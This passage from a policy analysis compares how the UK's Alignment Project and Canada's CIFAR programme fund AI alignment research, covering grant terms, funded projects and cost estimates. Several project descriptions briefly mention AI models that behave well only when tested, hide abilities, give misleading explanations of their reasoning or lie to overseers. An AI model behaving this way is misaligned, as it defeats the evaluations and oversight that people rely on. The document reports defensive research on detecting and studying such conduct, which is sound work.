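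The announcement date may also exaggerate the delay, because applicants could have learned their results earlier. The UK government used the AI Impact Summit in February to publicise new partners and money for the fund, according to its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and it had an obvious interest in announcing the grants at the same time. The additional money may also have lengthened the process by allowing AISI to fund more projects. A public fund that needs partners should expect such delays, and applicants should not hire anyone based on the published timetable.

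### Agreement, payment and reporting

The funder signs the grant agreement with the host organisation, not with the researcher. AISI allowed a week or two to review, sign and return its standard agreement, although other partners could use their own terms. If the researcher moved to another university during the project, the agreement would end. This rule is simple to administer but hard on younger academics, who often change jobs.

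Recipients own any intellectual property they create with the money. The Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and can sublicense it to others, so in principle it could let an AI company use a safety method that a grantee developed. AISI was less definite about publication, saying that any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of the money, and advising applicants to ask. Academics would have preferred a clear promise, since their careers depend on publishing.

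UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects that it funded directly and six to 24 months for Alignment Project grants in general. At a webinar in August 2025, applicants pointed out that this left little time to recruit a postdoctoral researcher. AISI replied that they could include recruitment in their timetable and that it would consider a start in March 2026. It would also pay for PhD students during a project, but not for a whole four-year PhD. Short projects may suit a department that budgets by the financial year, but they favour groups that already have staff available.

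Grants cover all eligible costs, including salaries, software, travel and a share of the host's rent and administration. They do not cover lobbying, staff training or equipment that the host will mostly use after the project. AISI pays in arrears, so the host of a two-year, £1 million project has to finance about £42,000 a month until AISI reimburses it. This protects the taxpayer if a project collapses, but a small non-profit might be unable to accept a grant without an advance. AISI considers a single advance payment in exceptional cases.

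Recipients typically have a monthly call with their research sponsor and report against financial and other measures agreed beforehand. They can deliver papers, code, simulations, experiments or prototypes, and they write a final report. If they can't finish, AISI reviews the case and, unless there is a good reason, may stop the funding or ask for part of it back. The exception for good reasons leaves room for honest failure. A theorist who finds that a conjecture is false can still write a useful paper about it, but AISI did not specify whether that would count as completing the project.

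### Computing, advice and investment

Some applicants needed computing power as much as money. The Alignment Project could offer credits for cloud computing and for paid access to commercial AI models, and AISI said it had a substantial computing budget with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and other providers. Applicants who needed dedicated hardware for security reasons could ask for it. An academic with a good idea for a new way of training a model, and a doctoral student to work on it, may still be unable to pay for the training runs, in which case the credits could be worth more than a salary.

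The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it also offered researchers from its alignment team as advisers throughout a project. That is an unusual benefit for an economist with no colleagues who work on alignment, but it depends on AISI keeping people who can give the advice.

Companies could instead sell shares to private investors in the coalition on normal venture capital terms. AISI left practical matters, such as the timing of offers, for later. Investment could suit a firm that sells monitoring software to AI developers, because it has a product and a possible customer. Grants had to remain the main instrument because investment could not suit work such as the theory of debate, where nobody would pay for the result.

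### How much money there was

AISI launched the fund with over £15 million for projects lasting up to two years. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the largest philanthropic funder in the field, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, less than the fund's starting budget. The article also compares the fund with the much larger £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British public funder.

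By February 2026 new partners had added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and AISI put the total available at £27 million. By August AISI said on its website that it had awarded "over £27 million" to "over 60 projects", so it had apparently committed the whole sum and perhaps a little more. Former members of the team have since spoken of a £30 million fund. They may have rounded up or counted later contributions, but there seems to be no public breakdown to confirm this, so the safest figure is just over £27 million.

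If all of that went to 60 projects, the average award was about £450,000. At that size, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, so the extra money nearly doubled the number of awards. The total may include the value of computing credits, in which case the average cash grant was smaller.

### The projects

Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reports that the 60 projects come from eight countries. The applicants came from 42. Four of the projects are Canadian and receive up to C$165,000 a year each, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). At least three grants went to Stanford. A competition on quality will usually concentrate money in strong universities, even if applications come from many countries.

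AISI describes the portfolio as a mix of mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Some grants pay people who already work on AI safety to do more of it, and others bring in researchers who mainly work in other areas.

LawZero's project, Scientist AI, is of the first kind. Besides the two components that propose and check hypotheses, it has a system that records where information on the web comes from and how far to trust it. Ordinary language models learn from text in which facts, opinions, jokes and threats look much the same. If a sentence is labelled as somebody's claim, a model should be less likely to repeat it as fact or copy the behaviour it describes. The components also communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This is useful only if the written reasoning actually produces the answer, and a capable model might write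 a reasonable explanation for a conclusion it reached another way. A grant suits this kind of work because LawZero already has its own research programme and would not want AISI to manage it.

Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris work on mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with which rules will lead people with their own interests and private information to behave as the designer wants. In an auction, the standard example, the seller does not know what the bidders are willing to pay, but good rules give them a reason to reveal it. Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues want to apply the same approach to the rules around an AI system. One part of the project models how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs follow.

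The other part is about memory, which designers can control in an AI system but employers cannot control in an employee. For instance, an overseer could ask a system why it took an action, erase the conversation and ask again. A human liar would remember the first story and repeat it, but the system would have to invent a matching story each time. The economists could work out when erasing memory helps the overseer and when it only makes the system less useful. Their theory will apply to real systems only to the extent that those systems respond to incentives fairly consistently, and researchers do not yet know how far language models do.

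Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training to reduce its errors. Many different settings can fit the training data about equally well, and researchers find it hard to predict which one a standard optimiser will reach. Two models could therefore give the same answers in training and behave differently later. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had already developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent. A standard optimiser is roughly like a ball that loses speed as it rolls through a landscape and comes to rest in a valley. Energy Conserving Descent is more like a ball that keeps its energy and goes on moving, and its designers can calculate how likely it is to be in any given region.

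The grant pays for trying this method at a meaningful scale. Silverstein and Ganguli will first test whether changing one component of modern language models makes training faster and better. They will then test whether they can use the method's predictability to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones. Steering is the difficult part, because the researchers also need to know which solutions are aligned, and they can't learn that from how likely each region is. A faster optimiser would also help companies build more capable models, whether or not the steering works. The fund's criteria do not explicitly test for this kind of side effect.

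Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more theoretical projects. Benjamin Van Roy is building a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. He and Ramesh Johari are also working on a project, led by the statistician John Duchi, on what data developers need for AI agents to reflect people's honest preferences. This question is basic to training on human feedback, because a person's choice between two answers may show what sounded good rather than what the person wanted.

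At the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping do experimental work that is much closer to AISI's own testing. They study whether models can detect when they are being tested, because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass an evaluation and still be dangerous in use. The group plans to openly release its benchmarks and code, along with recipes for deliberately training models with this problem, so that others can practise finding and removing it. The ELLIS Institute reports that the DSIT-funded grant supports five full-time researchers for two years, far longer than the four to six months the government had recommended for projects that AISI funds directly.

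Grants can also fund work that AISI might have done in-house, as this project shows. AISI already has staff who test models for misalignment, and they could probably have studied test awareness themselves. But it would have had to recruit five suitable researchers or move them from other problems, while the Tübingen group already had three established leaders. AISI will also be able to use the results, since the quality of its own tests depends on its ability to tell whether a model is pretending.

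It is too early to judge the fund by its results. A two-year project that began around the time of the announcement will end in early 2028, and recipients write their final report only when they finish. Projects that took four to six months should have finished by October 2026, but there seems to be no public overview of findings from the first round.

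## Handing the programme to a research body: Canada and CIFAR

AISI's own staff wrote the call for the Alignment Project, read the expressions of interest and coached the shortlisted applicants. A government that has no such staff, or needs them for other work, can pay an independent research organisation to do this. The organisation appoints the scientific leaders, and ministers may announce the winners but don't pick them.

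Canada delegates the investigator-led stream of its institute's research to CIFAR and keeps control of the other stream, which is at the National Research Council (NRC).

### The agreement with CIFAR

The federal register of grants and contributions lists a C$27 million contribution from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada to CIFAR, running from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. That is a little over half of the institute's initial C$50 million. The remaining C$23 million has to cover the NRC's projects, the institute's office and its international work.

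The register describes the purpose as research on critical questions about AI safety that will inform the government's understanding of the risks. CIFAR is expected to add to scientific knowledge, bring institutions together, help to train and keep skilled researchers, and give policymakers something they can use. The entry doesn't specify research subjects or a number of projects. The full agreement may be more specific, but under the terms in the register, officials would find it hard to complain that CIFAR had funded the wrong kind of safety research.

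CIFAR was an obvious choice because it already knew most of the likely applicants and had experience of paying their universities. Since 2017 it has run the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, a federal scheme that pays leading AI researchers to work in Canada. According to CIFAR (2026), the scheme now supports 143 researchers, each affiliated with one of three national institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

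The early awards went to the same network. All ten teams in the first round included at least one Chair, as did both of the larger teams that CIFAR funded later in 2025. This isn't evidence of favouritism, because many of the best candidates in Canada are probably Chairs. But a government that delegates to an established body also takes on that body's network. The next round, in 2026, went further beyond it, with only two of the eight teams listing a Chair.

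### Who set the agenda

CIFAR appointed two co-directors in December 2024. Nicolas Papernot is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, and Catherine Régis is a health law specialist at the Université de Montréal. The research council that advises them has nine other members, who come from the three national institutes, the NRC, the University of British Columbia and CIFAR (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

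When the programme began, CIFAR said it would support priorities identified by the government's institute. CIFAR also calls the programme independent. Both descriptions can be true because the government's priorities are broad enough to cover almost any proposal on AI safety. For 2025–26 they were to assess the risks of AI systems, study how the systems work and interact with the real world, and develop techniques for making them safer.

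The federal office's role also seems to have shifted. At the launch, the Government of Canada made the office responsible for overseeing the research agenda. A later ministerial briefing note from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes its role as policy coordination and international engagement instead. This may be only a change of wording, but it fits a programme in which academics choose the research questions.

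The co-directors made the choice that mattered most for alignment when they decided to start the programme with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, invasions of privacy and discrimination, rather than with the possibility that AI much more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival. They described this plan at a webinar in February 2025. They also excluded research on AI's environmental effects, to save resources. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, guided their first choice of topics.

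This was a reasonable way to spend small grants. A team with C$100,000 and a year can measure how well a tool detects forged videos, and a court or an election agency can soon use the result. The programme also had to appeal to academics from many disciplines, few of whom work on hypothetical systems. But much of the urgency of alignment research comes from systems that nobody has built yet, so this approach gave it a marginal place in the programme. AISI's alignment team had instead started by asking what a developer would need to show about a model slightly more capable than people.

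The co-directors did not rule the subject out. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) lists the loss of human control over increasingly autonomous systems among the problems the programme addresses. Still, politicians may credit the programme with more than it set out to do. At a conference in Montréal in September 2026, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, did not directly answer when asked whether AI posed an existential risk. He said the government took all risks seriously and pointed to the institute's funding (CityNews, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026).

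### Where the money has gone

CIFAR offers two kinds of award. A Catalyst Grant pays for a small, fairly risky project and can support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). If a first-round grant were split between two researchers, each would get C$50,000 and nothing would be left for computing. A Solution Network is a larger team that has two years to build something people can use.

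| Announced | Award | Projects | Amount per project | Total | Alignment projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Catalyst Grants, first round | 10 | C$100,000 for one year | C$1 million | 3 |
| November 2025 | Solution Networks | 2 | C$700,000 over two years | C$1.4 million | 0 |
| February 2026 | Canadian grants in the Alignment Project | 4 | C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second | C$660,000 | 4 |
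| March 2026 | Catalyst Grants, second round | 8 | About C$125,000 on average | Over C$1 million | 1 |
| Total | | 24 | | About C$4.1 million | 8 |

The first two rows add up to the C$2.4 million that CIFAR reported awarding in 2025, although Canada's International Development Research Centre, which funds research in poorer countries, co-funded one network. By the end of March 2026, almost a third of the agreement's term had passed, and CIFAR had announced awards worth about 15% of the C$27 million. The programme has other costs, and new schemes usually spend slowly at first. Awards were also speeding up, with C$1.7 million announced in the first three months of 2026. Even so, CIFAR will have to make much larger or more frequent awards to spend the money by 2029.

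### How many of the projects are alignment research

The last column of the table is a judgement based on the published descriptions. A project counts if its main aim is alignment and the work would still matter for more capable systems.

Three of the first ten Catalyst Grants meet this test. Bengio's project trains a model to propose hidden reasons behind what people say and judge how plausible each is, in the hope of building a monitor for AI agents. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, uses debate between AI agents to improve their reasoning about social rules, whereas AISI's debate research aims to help a human judge find the truth. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto is working on formal rules that people can read and an AI agent has to follow. Her system might, for example, extract such rules from a company's training manual.

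Neither Solution Network is doing alignment research. One is building a free tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence and invented material in legal documents. The other is developing the first bias and safety tests for Nigerian Pidgin, which over 140 million people speak and language models often mistake for offensive English (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). Both could do a lot of good, but they would be needed even if every model did exactly what its developers intended.

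The second Catalyst round went to the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). Its clearest alignment project comes from economists and a computer scientist at Waterloo and Cornell. Developers who train models on human feedback usually learn which of two answers a person prefers but not how strongly. The team proposes methods such as quadratic voting, in which one vote costs one credit, two cost four and three cost nine, so people spend heavily only on what they care about most. Another project studies whether an AI system's displays of empathy lead people to trust its medical advice too much. Its title includes "deceptive alignment", though alignment researchers use that term for a model that behaves well in training to hide other aims.

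On the stricter count, eight of the 24 projects qualify, and they received a little over a quarter of the money. A more generous count would add four, including a search for ways to break language models' safeguards and a study of how programmers can stay in control of AI coding tools, bringing the total to 12.

Half of those eight came through the Alignment Project. In the rounds that CIFAR ran itself, four of 20 projects were on alignment, and they received about an eighth of the money. CIFAR's job is AI safety in general, so this isn't a failure on its part. But a government that specifically wants alignment research shouldn't expect much of it from a broad programme in which researchers propose the topics. It has to name the subject when it provides the money, as Canada did in its partnership with the UK.

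### Canada's million dollars in the Alignment Project

In July 2025 the Canadian institute agreed to contribute C$1 million to AISI's fund through CIFAR. The money was "specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research", according to Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, so Canada paid for the Canadian winners of a British competition.

CIFAR announced four of them in February 2026. Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta asks whether developers can rely on further training to correct a model that starts to misbehave after release. The debate safety case that AISI's team sketched assumes that continued training will keep a model honest while a company uses it. Kong's statistical framework is meant to show when such corrections work and when developers need a more fundamental safeguard.

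Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, wants to estimate the probability of failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a developer who tests it in 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, but a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about ten daily. Jiang plans to adapt methods that statisticians use for rare events in other fields to language models.

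The other two projects are in Toronto. Zhijing Jin uses game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents that work together without supervision. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist, generates training data from simulations of high-energy physics. The researchers know which physical quantities produced the data, so they can check whether a model has learned those quantities or only patterns that happen to give the right answers. This is basic research on how models learn, and it will help alignment only indirectly.

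Each project receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second. That is about £90,000 at the exchange rate in the Government of Canada's (2025) announcement of the partnership, a fifth of the average award in the fund. Funding all four projects for two years would cost C$1.32 million, so either some will have to stop after the first year or Canada will have to add to its original C$1 million.

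Canada got a lot for contributing about 2% of the fund's eventual total. Its researchers could enter a competition with a detailed list of problems, specialist staff to help with proposals, and expert reviewers, which Canada would have struggled to organise for four grants. The winners also get computing and advice from abroad. Amazon offered the fund up to £5 million in cloud credits. Split equally among the 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each, nearly as much as a Canadian grant. Academics probably valued the credits, since Papernot had said in February 2025 that the federal government's C$2 billion for computing was "just keeping us afloat".

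Canada gave up most of its influence over the research questions. AISI wrote the scope, and its staff rejected most proposals at the first stage. As a partner, Canada could score proposals by its own criteria, but only those that passed that stage. Officials in Ottawa also missed the chance to learn from reading and debating hundreds of research ideas.

The arrangement also made Canada dependent on AISI's plans. AISI no longer expected to run a similar programme in 2026, and several members of the team that wrote the research agenda had left. Canada can still extend its four grants, but if it wants more alignment projects soon, CIFAR will have to hold its own competition or find another partner.

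### The larger commitment to LawZero

Canada has since put far more money into alignment outside the CIFAR agreement. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments announced about C$300 million for LawZero, Bengio's Montréal non-profit. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) gives Canada's share as C$150 million, which is more than five times the value of the whole CIFAR agreement. LawZero's Alignment Project grant was separate from the four that Canada paid for.

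This too is delegation, but to an organisation that does the research itself. LawZero will use the money to hire scientists, open an office in Berlin and build its own computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. A team of that size can attempt work that a one-year grant could not support, such as training a new kind of model at scale. The government is also taking a large risk on one scientist's idea that an AI system built to explain the world can safely supervise systems that act in it. CIFAR's 24 small projects spread the risk much better, but none of them could build such a system.

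### Speed, independence and expertise

Delegation can be quick. CIFAR announced the winners of the first Catalyst Grants 14 weeks after the deadline of 27 February 2025, while the Alignment Project took 23 weeks. But CIFAR was awarding ten grants of a fixed size to people it largely knew, while AISI had far more applications, from all over the world and with widely varying budgets. CIFAR was slower with the Solution Networks. It planned to open that call in late February 2025 and launched the two teams in November. The government saved time mainly because it did not have to recruit a grants team before it could start.

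Academics are also likely to trust a competition that other academics run. Papernot and Régis said the programme's research would generally be public and open source, so outsiders could check it. Because the institute has no regulatory powers, researchers can criticise a company's product without seeming to prepare a case against the company.

Political independence has already been useful. Justin Trudeau's government signed the agreement, but by the time CIFAR announced its first grants, Mark Carney was prime minister and Solomon was urging companies to adopt AI quickly. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported that the government had no plans to revive its predecessor's AI bill. The grants still went ahead, and the next round included studies of how chatbots change voters' opinions and of Indigenous communities' control over AI, subjects that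 a cautious ministry might have avoided.

CIFAR's independence is limited because it depends on federal money and the agreement ends in 2029. The co-directors were already presenting safety as a condition for AI adoption in early 2025, which suited the new government. They may believe this, but a body that hopes for renewal has a reason to describe its work in terms that ministers like.

The main drawback is that the government learns less. At AISI, research sponsors talk to grantees every month and can pass what they hear to colleagues who test models. In Canada, most of these conversations take place within CIFAR and the universities. Officials in Ottawa can still read the published papers, but they need some expertise of their own to tell whether Jiang's failure estimates, for example, are good enough to rely on. The government also has less control over the research agenda. If a new danger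 appears, the government can ask CIFAR to issue another call, but it can't reassign the researchers.

### What the National Research Council adds

The NRC stream exists partly to meet these needs, since the government employs NRC scientists and can tell them what to study. By late 2025 the stream had started 13 projects, including work on deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and methods for testing models. The NRC also has a member on CIFAR's research council, so at least one government scientist sees how the academic programme is developing.

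Government staff can do things that grantees can't easily do. Canada takes part in joint testing with other countries' institutes and has contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Canada and Australia lead the international network's research on AI-generated content. The institute has agreed to work with Cohere, Canada's best-known AI developer, on safety research. Ministers can also add money for urgent work. In December 2026, days after the government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its systems, Solomon gave the institute C$2 million for research on cyber defence, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Canada had set up the NRC stream to work on government priorities, including cybersecurity.

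The stream therefore gives the government a good deal of control over research on immediate problems. It does much less for alignment, where the project on autonomous agents is the closest and the rest mostly concern testing and misuse. An NRC scientist who builds deepfake detectors would not be well prepared to question a developer's claim that its model isn't hiding abilities during training.

The government is now investing more in its own capacity. Bennett Jones' *Canada's AI for All Strategy* reports that the national AI strategy of June 2026 includes C$50 million to expand the institute, for tracking new risks, technical research and evaluations of AI models. Tracking and evaluation suit government staff, but the institute has published little in this area so far. Its first blog post, on what evaluators should report about their tests, appeared in July 2026, 20 months after the institute's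 launch, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

Canada may also borrow expertise from the UK. The two countries renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026, and their joint statement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, says they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. A Canadian scientist could learn a lot about testing frontier models in a few months at AISI, but would probably have learned more about alignment theory there a year earlier, before Irving and his colleagues left.

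## What the same money buys in staff and in grants

Suppose a government institute has £10 million for alignment research and must choose between hiring researchers and awarding grants. AISI has published enough about its pay and grants to price both options roughly. It has said little about its overheads or the cost of computing per researcher, so a comparison needs assumptions, some of which greatly affect the result.

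### The price of a researcher-year

The cost of an in-house researcher-year (one person's full-time work for a year) starts with pay. According to AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement that closed at the end of September 2026, most offers to technical staff fall between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of an ordinary civil service salary and a "technical allowance". AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for possible future posts, gives the same bands.

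The middle band, Level 5, pays £105,000 to £115,000, of which £61,620 is base salary. AISI also makes pension contributions of 28.97% of base salary, or about £17,900. For a researcher on £110,000, employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax of 15% on pay above £5,000, adds about £15,800. The total is about £143,600, before office and equipment costs.

In 2025 UK AISI offered the same £105,000 to £115,000 at Level 5 for a research manager in the alignment team, but with a higher base salary of £55,805. The higher base doesn't change the employee's pay, but at the current rate it adds about £1,700 a year to AISI's pension contributions, which the advertised total doesn't include.

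AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets grant applicants calculate their overheads in detail or claim 20% of labour costs with no further paperwork. The comparison uses 20% for both grants and in-house staff. It also assumes that every researcher needs £50,000 a year for computing and other direct costs, and that the typical grantee is a postdoctoral researcher paid about £50,000, who costs a university about £65,000 with tax and pension.

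| | AISI researcher, Level 5 | University researcher on a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, payroll tax and pension | £143,600 | £65,000 |
| Overheads at 20% | £28,700 | £13,000 |
| Computing and other direct costs | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Cost of one researcher-year | £222,300 | £128,000 |
| Researcher-years for £10 million | 45 | 78 |

The grant figure is probably not too low. The ELLIS Institute's project on test awareness supports five full-time researchers for two years. If its award was within the fund's usual limit of £1 million, the project costs at most £100,000 per researcher-year.

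On these assumptions, grants buy about 1.7 times as much research time. But a Level 5 employee is usually more experienced than a postdoc, and the advantage disappears if one such employee gets as much done as 1.7 postdocs. Grants can also pay for senior researchers' time cheaply, because a professor whose university already pays their salary may supervise a project for a small part of the budget.

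### How the result changes

| Change to the assumptions | Staff researcher-years | Grant researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 78 |
| No computing costs, as in pure theory | 58 | 128 |
| £200,000 of computing per researcher-year | 27 | 36 |
| AISI hires at Level 3 (about £70,000) | 63 | 78 |
| AISI hires at Level 6 (about £130,000) | 39 | 78 |
| Grantees cost as much as AISI staff | 45 | 45 |
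| University overheads equal all pay costs | 45 | 56 |
| AISI staff cost £660,000 each | 15 | 78 |

Grants have the greatest advantage over hiring in theoretical research, where almost all the money goes on pay. The advantage is smaller for large experiments, because a cloud provider charges a ministry and a university roughly the same. Grants to well-paid researchers at non-profits may buy no more research time than hiring would.

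Changing overheads within the usual range makes less difference. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency lets its grantees claim overheads of 25% of labour costs and 5% of all other costs. Under that formula, £10 million would buy 43 years of in-house staff time or 75 years of grantees' time. The gap shrinks if universities charge full overheads equal to the researcher's pay.

The last row divides AISI's annual budget, £66 million, by 100 technical staff. AISI has more than 100, so the true average is somewhat lower. The average also includes spending on grants, policy staff, operations and computing for model tests, so it overstates what one more theorist would cost. But £222,300 may be too low, because a larger research team eventually needs more managers, security and support. An institute with spare office space and support staff can use the lower figure, while one starting from nothing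 would probably pay closer to the average.

### Separate approaches and length of projects

£10 million would pay for 22 grants at the Alignment Project's average award of about £450,000. The average cash award may be lower, because UK AISI could provide part of an award as computing credits. If the £27 million includes the £5 million in cloud credits that Amazon offered, the average cash award was about £367,000, and £10 million would pay for 27 grants.

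Grant sizes also vary widely around the average. The money would fund ten projects at the usual maximum of £1 million, or 111 one-year projects at the size of the Canadian grants, about £90,000 a year.

Over two years, £10 million would pay for 22 people at AISI. In groups of five, they could pursue four or five approaches at a time. The 22 grants would pay for 39 people, an average of fewer than two per project. Funding more projects helps when nobody knows which approach will work. As an invented example, if each of the 22 projects had an independent 5% chance of producing an important method, the probability of at least one success would be 68%. Five in-house projects would each need about a 20% chance to match that.

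The chances are not really independent, because the same staff choose the projects from one set of priorities. A group of five may also be able to do things that two people can't. A large experiment takes several engineers to build, and two postdocs on separate grants at different universities can't easily pool their time.

Grants are also short. The average award covers about three and a half researcher-years, which could mean seven people for six months or nearly two people for two years. Few universities can find seven suitable researchers at short notice, so the two-year version is more likely. Grantees who need more time can ask for additional money, but UK AISI does not guarantee it. With the same £10 million, UK AISI could employ 15 people in-house for three years and move them between projects.

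The grant rules also pass some financial risk to the recipients. AISI pays in pounds, at the exchange rate on the day of the application, and does not cover contingency costs. If the pound fell by 5% against the Canadian dollar during a project, a Toronto team would lose 5% of its budget in local currency. This makes the grant look cheaper to the funder, but a careful university may propose less work in response.

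### The institute's time

None of these sums includes the time an institute's staff spend running a fund. In its guidance for the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute (AISI) set aside four weeks for coaching shortlisted applicants, though in its answers to them it said coaching usually takes three. AISI has not published how many hours its research sponsors worked, so the estimates here are illustrative.

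| Task | Assumption | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Reading expressions of interest | 800 proposals, two readers, one hour each | 213 |
| Coaching shortlisted applicants | 101 proposals, one day a week for four weeks | 404 |
| Supervising projects | 60 projects, half a day a month for two years | 720 |
| Total | | 1,337 |

With 220 working days in a year, this comes to about six researcher-years. At Level 5 pay plus overheads, they would cost a little over £1 million, or about 4% of the £27 million. The same share of a £10 million fund would be about £390,000. These estimates leave out grants officers, lawyers, outside reviewers and board members. If sponsors spent two days a week on each shortlisted proposal instead of one, the total would rise to nearly eight researcher-years.

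The 4% is a small share of the fund, but the work falls on a few specialists at particular times. Providing 404 days of coaching in four weeks would take 20 people working full-time. The alignment team was probably smaller than that, so either AISI borrowed researchers from its other teams or many sponsors gave less than a day a week. Six researcher-years would occupy a team of ten full-time for more than half a year.

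Hiring also takes time. Technical applicants go through one or two skills tests and two to four interviews, according to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. If AISI spent a day of staff time on each of ten candidates for every post, filling 22 posts would take 220 days, or one researcher-year. Staff also need managers for as long as they stay, which a calculation based on salaries leaves out.

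### The applicants' time

Most of the cost of a grant competition falls on the applicants. For *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (2013), Herbert, Barnett and colleagues surveyed Australian researchers who had applied for medical research grants in 2012. A proposal took an average of 34 working days, or 38 for a new one and 28 for a resubmission. The 3,727 proposals in that round took an estimated 550 working years, worth A$66 million in salaries, and about a fifth of them won funding. Researchers who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to succeed.

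The Alignment Project's first stage took much less work. A 1,200-word expression of interest might take five days, including time to think of a project and agree a budget, and a full application might take another 20. On these estimates, the 800 or so applicants spent about 6,000 days between them, or 27 working years, which is 100 days for each grant awarded. If they had all written applications as long as the Australian ones, the total would have been about 124 working years.

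£27 million buys about 211 researcher-years at the price assumed for grantees. The short form therefore kept applicants' effort to about 13% of the research the fund paid for, instead of the nearly 60% a long form would have taken. The success rate was about 7.5%, roughly a third of the Australian rate, so a long first-stage application would have been very wasteful.

Grant competitions can waste effort even when every applicant behaves sensibly. Suppose ten researchers compete for one grant and each spends an extra week polishing a proposal. All ten proposals improve, but nobody's chances change much, and ten weeks are lost. No researcher can safely skip the extra week, because the others won't. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2019), Gross and Bergstrom use a mathematical model to find that when a funder can support only a few proposals,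 the effort wasted on writing proposals may be comparable to the scientific value of the funded research. The waste is greater if researchers also compete for reasons other than the science, such as promotion.

Some of this effort is useful, since writing a proposal can improve the plan. That is especially true of the Alignment Project's second stage, where applicants had help from a research sponsor and a better than even chance of winning funding.

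Gross and Bergstrom suggest two remedies. A funder can hold a partial lottery, in which it rejects weak proposals and draws the winners at random from the rest, so that applicants gain little from polishing their proposals further. It can also fund people for what they have already achieved, which AISI partly did by asking applicants for their publications. A third option is to make smaller awards. With an average of £200,000 instead of £450,000, £27 million would have paid for 135 projects and about 17% of applicants would have won, but each project would have had less than half as much money.

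Public funders are already trying to cut these costs. In September 2026 UKRI, the UK's main research funder and a partner in the Alignment Project, set a target to at least halve the time it takes to process grants by 2031. Its plans include letting staff reject weak applications early, which AISI's research sponsors already did, and asking universities to limit the number they submit. It will also use distributed peer review more, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. This helps the funder find reviewers quickly but adds to the applicants' work.

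### Co-funding as leverage

A grant fund can attract outside money that an institute's payroll usually can't. If a government puts in £10 million and partners add £10 million, the same public spending funds twice as much research, a multiplier of 2. Calculating the multiplier for the Alignment Project requires the UK government's share of the £27 million, which neither AISI nor its parent department seems to have published. The published contributions only allow a range for the multiplier.

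The UK government put OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, and Canada's C$1 million is worth about £0.5 million. If British public bodies paid for everything else, their share was £20.9 million. That is the highest plausible figure, because Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and others also supported the fund. If partners provided all of the £12 million added by February 2026, as well as Canada's money, the British share was at most £14.5 million. That maximum falls to £9.5 million if the original £15 million also included Amazon's £5 million in credits.

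Some of the partners' money would have gone to alignment research anyway. A philanthropist with a fixed AI safety budget may have moved money from one grant to another, and an AI company might otherwise have spent its contribution on its own alignment team. Only the extra money counts as leverage, so the second multiplier in the table assumes that half of the partners' money was extra.

| What partners contributed | British public share | Multiplier, all extra | Multiplier, half extra |
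|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Canada only | £20.9 million | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| All of the later £12 million, and Canada | £14.5 million | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| The same, with Amazon's credits | £9.5 million | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The middle row is probably the most reasonable starting point. On that assumption, £10 million of public money would fund about £14 million of research, or 112 researcher-years instead of 78. The true figure could be higher if the smaller partners gave a lot at the start. It could also be lower, because cloud credits cost their provider less than the list price and the recipient may not use them all.

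AISI did not fully control the partners' money either. DSIT's standard grant agreement applies only to the projects that the department funds, and Canada's share went to Canadian researchers. The multiplier therefore measures how much research AISI helped bring about, which may be more than it could direct to its own priorities.

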